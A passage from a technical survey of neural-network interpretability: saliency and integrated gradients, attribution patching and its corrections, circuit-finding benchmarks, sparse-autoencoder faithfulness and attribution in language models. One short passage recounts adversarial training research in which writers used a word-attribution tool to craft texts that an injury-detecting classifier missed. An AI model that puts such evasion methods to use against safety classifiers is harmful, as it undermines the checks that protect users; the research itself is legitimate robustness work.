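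In the talk, Olah also explains that he instead wants to recover the equivalent of source code for a neural network. A compiled program has source code that people can read, but training produces a network's parameters directly, without any source code. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one unit responds to cars. Its weights show that units for windows excite it when they are active near the top and units for wheels excite it when they are active near the bottom. A saliency map for a photograph of a car might mark the same windows and wheels, but it wouldn't show that the network has separate units for them or that the car unit's response depends on their arrangement.

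For another group of units, which detect curves, the researchers wrote the weights by hand from their understanding of how the units worked. Olah treats this as strong evidence that their understanding was right. No one could do this from a saliency map, because it doesn't specify any weights.

### Where recent definitions draw the line

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. They therefore place input attribution outside mechanistic interpretability, though they see a role for it in finding inputs that researchers can ablate.

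Of these conditions, the one about internals matters most, because input attribution methods treat everything between input and output as a black box. Barez and colleagues describe a spectrum from correlational to causal methods and place attribution short of the causal end. But occlusion is an intervention, and a gradient describes what a small intervention would do. Calling these methods correlational would obscure the more important difference, their treatment of internals.

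Researchers don't consistently apply the line between mechanistic and other methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that people now often classify probing as mechanistic, although it is much older than the term "mechanistic interpretability". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Under Barez and colleagues' standard, a probe becomes mechanistic only when researchers then intervene on what it found. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label often reflects a researcher's community. They cite one guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique.

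### Whether a map adds anything to test examples

Casper, who led the trojan experiment described in the previous section, raises an objection that applies even when the goal isn't to find a mechanism. He argues that an attribution map shows only which features of an individual input the model responded to, and that a developer could learn the same thing by running the model on test examples and looking for features that accompany particular behaviours. Since each map covers a single input, a collection of maps is also a poor guide to inputs unlike those already examined, where unexpected failures tend to occur.

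The earlier argument about IG supports part of this. If a method depends only on the function a network computes, anyone who runs the network often enough can learn whatever the method would show. But that can take many runs. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, while changing the values one at a time would take 150,528 runs. It is also harder to spot the relevant feature by looking through test examples when nearly all of them contain it. A developer whose photographs of horses all carry a watermark would have to think of removing it to see whether it matters, and might get that idea from a map.

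Experiments are needed to show whether maps do this often enough to be worth having. When Casper made the argument in 2023, he knew of no study that compared attribution with examining test examples. He acknowledged one case in which attributions helped people discover something new about a model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to detect text in which someone gets injured. They paid people to write passages that it missed. A tool showed the writers which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The writers needed 13 minutes per successful passage with the tool and 20 minutes without it.

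The suggested replacements may account for much of that saving, so the result doesn't show how much the attributions alone helped. The work also took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to an existing passage. But the writers used the scores to decide what to try next, then checked the result by running the classifier. Casper's objection doesn't rule out this use. His argument is stronger against maps that people look at and never follow up.

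### The case for a single field of attribution

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of component attribution appeared in the first section, think that researchers have made too much of the boundary. They compare three kinds of attribution, which assign credit for a model's output to parts of the input, to training examples or to internal components. Different communities developed them, but the techniques match closely:

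| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one and measure the effect | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average the effect over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Gradient saliency, IG | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many such changes | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

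Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. COAR disables random sets of components many times and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which ones were disabled, much as LIME does with parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs, training data and components shares the same main difficulties, including heavy computation and the lack of a correct answer to compare with, and that researchers in each area could learn from what the others have tried.

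The experiments on GPT-2 small support them on this point. When the name movers were disabled, other heads took over, so removing the name movers understated their importance. Removing a word understates its importance in the same way when either of two words is enough for the answer. Ablating a head can also give the rest of the model activations unlike those that occurred in training, just as a grey patch can make a photograph unlike any training image. People who had followed the arguments about removal tests for saliency maps could have expected both problems.

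But two scores computed with the same technique can support different conclusions. Removing the hidden unit lowers the output by 0 in network $P$ and by 2 in network $Q$, so component scores can distinguish two networks that get the same input map. The calculation is the same kind of subtraction as in occlusion, but it gives a different answer because it's applied to a part that the networks don't share.

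The score of 2 shows that the hidden unit matters at this input, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism, which is that the unit calculates how far $a$ exceeds $b$. To find that out, a researcher would have to look at the unit's weights or watch its value over many inputs.

### Plausible findings in random networks

Some saliency methods lost credibility because their maps looked much the same for random and trained networks. Mechanistic methods have a similar problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without careful experimental design, many early probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

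Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of trained language models and of models with the same architecture but random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature, and automatically scored how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were broadly similar for trained and random models across several model sizes.

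One likely reason is that even in a random transformer, the residual connections pass each word's embedding from layer to layer. An SAE can then find a feature that is active only on the word "drink", and such a feature is easy to describe. The description is true, but it isn't evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it to produce its output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, argues that attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce convincing explanations of random networks. The title refers to a well-known neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent brain activity because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for chance. The paper recommends that researchers treat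 an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

This rules out one simple argument against saliency maps, that they are unreliable and mechanistic methods are the reliable replacement. Mechanistic methods can also find patterns that mean little. A behavioural check helps in some cases. GPT-2 small with random weights wouldn't prefer "Mary" to "John", so there would be no preference for a circuit to preserve. But without a test of its effects, an SAE feature with a convincing description is about as unreliable as a convincing heat map.

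### What has declined

The evidence that researchers have turned away from input attribution comes mostly from how they describe their own field, both in Olah's recollections and in the scope of recent surveys. Barez and colleagues say they discuss SHAP, LIME, IG and saliency maps but do not cover them in depth, and they give input attribution about one page in a main text of more than 120. This limited coverage reflects a definition of the field that excludes input attribution from the start, so it doesn't independently measure how many people use these methods.

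Part of the decline also reflects a shift in research from images to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers mentioned the main computer vision conference as mentioned any of the main language conferences. Language researchers occasionally borrowed gradient saliency from work on images but relied more on probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons. When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, saliency maps had never been the standard tool for studying them.

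Many people in mechanistic interpretability also arrived after that. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they often came from outside machine learning, drawn by concern about the risks of advanced AI, and popular guides for newcomers began their language model readings with papers from 2021 or 2022. These researchers probably never used saliency maps, so they didn't give them up because of the sanity checks or the impossibility theorem. It is therefore hard to tell how much the critical papers contributed to the decline, although they clearly influenced some of the field's founders.

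Researchers in the field still use input maps to some extent. Papers on circuits, including the one on GPT-2 small, show attention patterns as a kind of saliency map for the input, and they now more often support these patterns with interventions.

The evidence supports a decline in mechanistic researchers' acceptance of input attribution as an answer, since few of them would now present an input map on its own as an account of how a model works. It does not measure how many papers are published on these methods or how widely they are used. A count of papers would have to separate mechanistic interpretability from areas such as medical imaging and computer vision, and the number of papers on input attribution could grow even as its share of interpretability research shrank. New baselines, paths and tests for input attribution were still appearing in 2026, when Barez and colleagues described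 these methods as widely used for explanation and debugging.

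## Gradient attribution applied to a model's internal components

Activation patching directly measures how much an internal component matters, using two prompts that differ in a controlled way. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use two prompts that name a city and leave the country blank, one for Barcelona and one for Beijing. They run the model on the Beijing prompt and store its activations. Then they run it on the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with the stored value, let the later layers recompute, and record how much the log probability of "Spain" changes. A large change means the component affected the answer.

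Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron counts separately at every position. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but takes it with respect to the components instead of the pixels or words.

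### From a measured effect to a gradient

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ its activation on the second, and $M$ the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits. With everything else about the first prompt held fixed, activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

If $\delta$ is small, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

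$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The forward passes give $\delta$ for every component and the backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the formula is essentially gradient times input with a baseline. Here the baseline is an activation the model produces on a related prompt, which is easier to defend than a black image or a zero embedding.

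The approximation can be poor when $\delta$ is large. For example, if $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 3, the true change is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates $2 \times 2 = 4$, half the true value. If $a$ moves from 3 to 1 instead, the true change is $-8$ and the estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$. The size of the estimate therefore depends on which prompt the researcher starts from.

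Averaging the gradient along the path, as integrated gradients (IG) does, improves the first-order estimate. The gradient $2a$ rises from 2 to 6 and averages 4, which gives $4 \times 2 = 8$. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor series, $\tfrac{1}{2} M''(a)\,\delta^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 4 = 4$, also raises the estimate from 4 to 8. This second-order correction is exact here only because the function is quadratic.

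### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes up to 12 billion parameters. They use it to decide which components to measure by activation patching, working down from the largest estimated effect. This exposes components with inflated estimates. Components with large effects but tiny estimates are a bigger problem, because they rank so low that nobody measures them. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

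One source of error is saturation in the attention heads. A head sets each attention weight by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from another position it can attend to. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid function of how well it matches the query, relative to the other positions. Suppose this relative match is 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The attention weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of only $0.0025 \times (-8) = -0.02$.

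The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual connections, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. In the example, zeroing the gradient through the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. They then average the absolute values of these estimates.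 The average may overstate a component's effect, but the later measurement corrects that. The extra passes help less when researchers average over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only for particular pairs.

Attribution patching with both changes, called AtP\*, found the most important components with less compute than plain attribution patching, except where there was little cancellation to repair and the extra passes did not help. Plain attribution patching beat every other shortcut tested, such as patching components in blocks. Both versions did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

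AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch many random subsets of the components that AtP\* did not rank near the top. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average for those that don't. If effects roughly add up, a small difference means the component can't have a large effect of its own. They use these differences to compute an upper bound on the missed effects at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

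### Scoring the connections between components

A circuit also specifies which components pass information to which. GPT-2 small, the model in the study of sentences with two names, has 32,491 such connections, or edges, between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

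where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss is the metric with its sign reversed. Because the gradient is the one at the input of $v$, the score covers only what $u$ contributes through $v$, and leaves out its other routes to the output.

EAP has the same trouble with flat regions as the plain gradient, so Hanna and colleagues combined it with IG. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions and averages the gradient over the blends. Unlike the embeddings, the internal activations don't generally move in a straight line, so the scores need not satisfy completeness. A variant that blends the activations themselves is slower by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

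EAP-IG also works with some losses that EAP can't use. If a task has no obvious pair of answers to compare, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far patching shifts the model's whole distribution over next words. This divergence is zero on the original prompt, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

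Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb, and the altered prompt has "key" instead of "keys". To test a circuit, they ran the original sentence but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the altered sentence, then checked whether the model still preferred a plural verb. The circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits from exact activation patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

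They also questioned an earlier argument for EAP, that its circuits shared most of their components with circuits researchers had worked out by hand. They found that high overlap doesn't always mean a circuit is faithful. A circuit with nearly all the right edges can still fail if one of the missing edges carries the answer to the output.

### Taking the gradient of a simpler model

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps a single backward pass but changes what it differentiates. It replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones that give the same values on the prompt in question, and multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of this linearised model. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these for the Llama 3 models:

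| Step | What the model computes | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A vector divided by a measure of its size | The measure of size |
| SiLU activation | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid | $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | An average of value vectors, weighted by attention | The attention weights |

Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, each gets half the gradient.

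The SiLU rule shows why this can help. At $x = 2$, the output is $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$. The true slope is 1.09, so gradient times input with a zero baseline gives 2.18, which is 24% too high. With $\sigma(x)$ held fixed, the slope is 0.88 and the score equals the output exactly. For nonzero baselines, the match is only approximate.

However, because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, its scores omit any effect a component has on where a later head attends. The signal to avoid "John" in GPT-2 small works through this effect.

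Arora and colleagues compared RelP with IG on four subject–verb agreement tasks, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They selected components on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The tests used the original model, so the linearisation affected only which components they selected. RelP gave better circuits in almost all settings and used one backward pass, compared with ten for IG. Around 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it.

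Where researchers read the activations matters at least as much as which attribution method they use. With integrated gradients, circuits built from neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the blocks' outputs.

Attribution graphs, the output of a technique called circuit tracing, also depend on a linearised replacement model. Each graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are internal units that are active on that prompt, often features from transcoders. Transcoders are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP block using features that are each active on few inputs. With the remaining non-linear steps held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activation times a constant. For example, if a feature for a city has an activation of 4 and the constant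 linking it to a feature for a state is 0.5, the city feature contributes 2 to the state feature's input. This contribution is the city feature's direct effect on the state feature, and it is exact within the replacement model.

An attribution graph built with transcoders may not be exact for the original model, because transcoders reproduce the activations imperfectly. This leaves error terms in the graph that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues avoided these by building graphs from the model's own neurons. On questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as the step from city to state. They then tested these neurons in the original model, which the graph alone does not do, and could change the model's answer by changing their activations.

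### Results on a common benchmark

In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit-finding methods on four language models and four kinds of task. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it gives the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than a model in which every component has been replaced. Their score for a method, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance from 1 across all sizes, so lower is better. Some of the results were:

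| Method | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen-2.5, two names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
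| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, but its lead on this score is narrow. It averages 0.068 across all eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP. Without the result for Qwen-2.5 on sentences with two names, plain EAP would be slightly ahead.

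The score also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to study by hand. It averages evenly over the share of edges kept, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the score.

Exact activation patching did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though the other methods try to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that patching measures the effect of replacing one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when everything outside a circuit changes at once. If so, even a perfect estimate of each edge's effect wouldn't guarantee a good circuit.

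They also trained a small model to contain a circuit they had specified in advance, much as others planted watermarks and trojans to test saliency maps. Given a random edge from that circuit and a random edge from outside it, EAP-IG with blended activations ranked the circuit edge higher 81% of the time, plain EAP did so 73% of the time, and exact activation patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance.

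Later entries have improved on these scores. Arora and colleagues report that RelP did best among attribution methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of a slower method that learns which edges to prune. On the private test set, this combination matched EAP-IG's average distance from the full model, 0.03, and scored higher on a second measure, which rewards circuits for performing the task well (1.83 against 1.59). A value above 1 on that measure means the circuits on average favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help with a task, but they describe the model less accurately.

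### Errors from the rest of the network

The fixes in AtP\* concern particular places where gradients go wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where most of the error comes from in general. They expanded the effect of a patch to second order:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. It describes the curvature of everything between the component and the output. They compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors of more than 750%. Most of the error therefore comes from how the layers downstream respond to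 the changed activation.

This does not make the attention fix in AtP\* redundant. Zhang and Wang studied the outputs of attention heads and MLP neurons, while saturated attention affects queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it scores different units.

The correction needs only the product of $H$ and $\delta$, which takes one additional backward pass and avoids computing $H$ in full, which would be impractical. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang split large patches into several steps. For example, when $M(a) = a^3$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 26. The first-order estimate is 6, a single second-order step gives 18, and two second-order steps give 24. Doubling the number of steps here cuts the error from 8 to 2, and in general the bound on the error shrinks with the square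 of the number of steps.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
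| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too slow |

The correction works well on sentences with two names in most models, but hardly at all on factual questions. Curvature alone doesn't seem to explain this. By completeness, IG along the path of the patch should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma-2-2B it is still off by about 40%. On Pythia-410M, its error was 18.8% with about four times as much compute, no better than with ten steps. Some of the remaining error probably has another source, such as a difference between what is patched in the estimates and what is patched in the measurements.

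The corrections also require a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head and prompt, and it has no approximation error. It isn't clear why a researcher would correct an estimate when measuring the effect directly takes no more computation. The analysis is more useful for showing which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For $a^2$ between $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, the score is $4/4 = 1$, which correctly indicates that the error is as large as the estimate.

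In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of one attention head, which detects repeated names, by a factor of 4.4. The head's true effect ranks seventh among all heads, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, so a list of the top 20 would leave it out. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend as a warning level. The second-order correction moves the head up to 12th.

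*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) builds on the observation that, on any one prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components to find their true effects, takes the median error, and adds it to all the unchecked estimates. For example, if five sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.03. The method uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

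With 256 measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons, the correction reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The practical gain is smaller than it sounds, because both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons on Gemma. The correction mostly improves the estimates of less important neurons.

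The same idea works across prompts, but less dependably. If a component's error tends to recur, researchers can measure it on a few prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on the others. On factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% relative to uncorrected estimates. On sentences with two names, it raised the error by 52% for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The sampled components had large estimates, so their errors may not have been typical.

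### Features of sparse autoencoders

Attribution patching works the same way for SAE features, using the change in a feature's activation instead of a neuron's. A feature with a convincing description may still have little effect on the output, so researchers also need to know whether its attribution score is accurate.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores reflect the causal effects of features in GPT-2 small, using film reviews. They trained a small classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder at the seventh layer to predict whether a review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction. To check the scores, they changed the features' activations inside GPT-2 and measured how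 the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

Across 116 features, SHAP and IG scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the measured effect. Their correlations with the direction of the effect were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right about causes. The methods share much of their mathematics, so they can make the same mistakes.

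However, the experiment is too harsh a test of the attribution methods, because they explained the classifier's output while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. A feature might help the classifier recognise a positive review without GPT-2 using it to choose the next word. Low agreement could therefore reflect a difference between the two models, even if every score was faithful to the classifier.

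A second test used sentences that Xie and Al-Moubayed had edited. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the scores distinguished the features that had changed from the others at 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but the result was only 0.52 when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. The deletion result resembles the problem with black pixels under a black baseline. A feature that is inactive on most sentences has an average value near zero, so when a deletion switches it off, its score is probably near zero too.

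SAE features also did no better than ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. In one test, they looked for the units in which a model stores the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Giving those units in Gemma-2 the values they have on another question should make the model choose the answer in the position that was correct for that other question. Averaged over layers, this worked 63% of the time with ordinary dimensions and 54% with SAE features.

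### What patching can confirm

All these error rates can be measured because attribution patching predicts how much the output will change if one activation replaces another. Anyone with access to the model can test that prediction for any component by making the replacement. Most saliency methods don't predict anything this specific. However, patching creates unusual combinations of activations, since no ordinary prompt would produce one activation from the Beijing prompt alongside the rest from the Barcelona prompt.

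The measured effect depends on the pair of prompts. Mueller and colleagues give an example from the sentences with two names. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, patching shows how the model chooses between the right name and a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the need for matched prompts makes every circuit depend on how researchers wrote the prompts. It proposes finding circuits from gradients that stay similar across paraphrases of the same prompt. Zhang and Wang cite an analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, who found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings varied.

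Even if patching confirms every score in a circuit, the circuit may not be very specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits for six tasks in five models. For each task, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, the shared components typically made up 89% of the circuit for a single example.

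But these circuits were not specific to their tasks. With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. This is largely because the circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same MLP blocks. Each block holds thousands of neurons, and ablating it disables all of them, including those that other tasks need.

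Li and Subramani got the opposite result when they built circuits from individual neurons. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's circuit, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. This seems to conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, but the circuits differ greatly in size. Even Li and Subramani's smallest neuron circuits contained more than 2,000 neurons for each example, so a few hundred important neurons could recur reliably while the rest varied. The agreement tasks also used sentences built from fixed templates, which should make the same neurons recur more often.

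The choice of attribution method had a surprisingly large effect on the resulting circuits. For the same task, circuits of heads and MLP blocks from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who used only one method could therefore mistake its bias toward certain components for a property of the model.

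## Where attribution maps are still used, and whether they help

Outside research on mechanisms, people still use attribution mainly to score pixels and words. Hospitals use the maps to show doctors which parts of an image led to a diagnosis. Developers look at maps of misclassified images to see whether the background misled the network. Companies put heat maps in their systems' documentation. Users of language models want to know which passage of a long prompt an answer came from. Most of the evidence on whether the maps help comes from studies of doctors.

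Free software has made attribution methods easy to run. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) credits Captum, a PyTorch library, with standardising how people apply and compare them. Inseq does a similar job for models that generate text, and Captum has its own interface for language models. The 16 methods that Casper and colleagues tested on planted trojans came from Captum. A developer can switch methods by changing a line or two of code, which makes it easy to try several and keep the map that looks best. If the user doesn't choose a baseline for integrated gradients (IG), Captum uses all zeros, which for images normalised in the usual way is the average colour, not black.

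Jia and colleagues say the standard procedure is to train the strongest available classifier and then add a heat map. They found that studies of semiconductor inspection presented such maps without measuring whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

### Eye screening in Navarre

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain introduced in 2020. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse photographs each patient's eyes, and a general practitioner decides whether an ophthalmologist should look at the photographs. The tool, NaIA-RD, uses three neural networks, one to select the most useful photographs, one to check their quality and one to detect disease. The general practitioner sees the tool's proposal before assessing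 the photographs.

When NaIA-RD proposes a referral because of disease, it also marks the suspected lesions. It computes IG through Captum with 20 points on the path, clusters the scores and draws circles on the photograph. The doctor sees the circles but not the scores or the baseline. The tool draws no circles when it proposes no referral, so they can't alert the doctor to a lesion that the network missed.

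Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the tool was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards. Three of the four doctors changed their referral criteria and became more sensitive to disease. The doctors accepted at least 94.6% of the tool's proposals not to refer, but only 23.4% to 86.6% of its proposals to refer. An ophthalmologist who reviewed a sample of the rejected referrals judged that 93% should have gone ahead. The circles evidently did not always persuade the doctors, although some of the proposals to refer were made because of poor image quality and had no circles. Nobody used the tool without the circles, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

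### What a token score refers to

A classifier gives one prediction, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token then becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map for "noir" could highlight "black" or the three French words before it, because both help to predict "noir". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until the user has settled five choices:

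| Choice | Options in the example |
|---|---|
| Output to explain | "noir", or the whole French sentence |
| Score of that output | Logit, probability or log probability |
| Parts that can receive credit | The prompt alone, or also the French words already written |
| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the French words already written |
| How the model generates text | Left to right, or by filling in masked tokens |

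If the output is the whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, a natural score is its log probability:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To test the resulting map, a researcher changes the prompt and recomputes the probability of the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer would test something else.

Nguyen calls one common mistake the self-attribution fallacy. A developer finds an invented fact in a summary and computes an attribution map for one of its tokens. Most of the credit goes to the summary's earlier words, so the developer concludes that the source document had no part in the error. But the map only shows which words helped to predict that token. To find out which part of the document was involved, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the document's words alone.

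To see how much this matters, Nguyen applied IG to OLMoE, a small open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. On average, the words the model had already written received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, largely the one that marks the start of the text. Holding the written words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the first, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

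Even the choice between a probability and its logarithm reordered the tokens, with a correlation of 0.47. With a plain gradient this could not happen. If $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla \ell_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla \ell_v, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

so the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_t$, which is the same for every input token. IG averages gradients along a path on which $p_t$ keeps changing. It therefore gives different weights to different points of the path, and the ranking can change.

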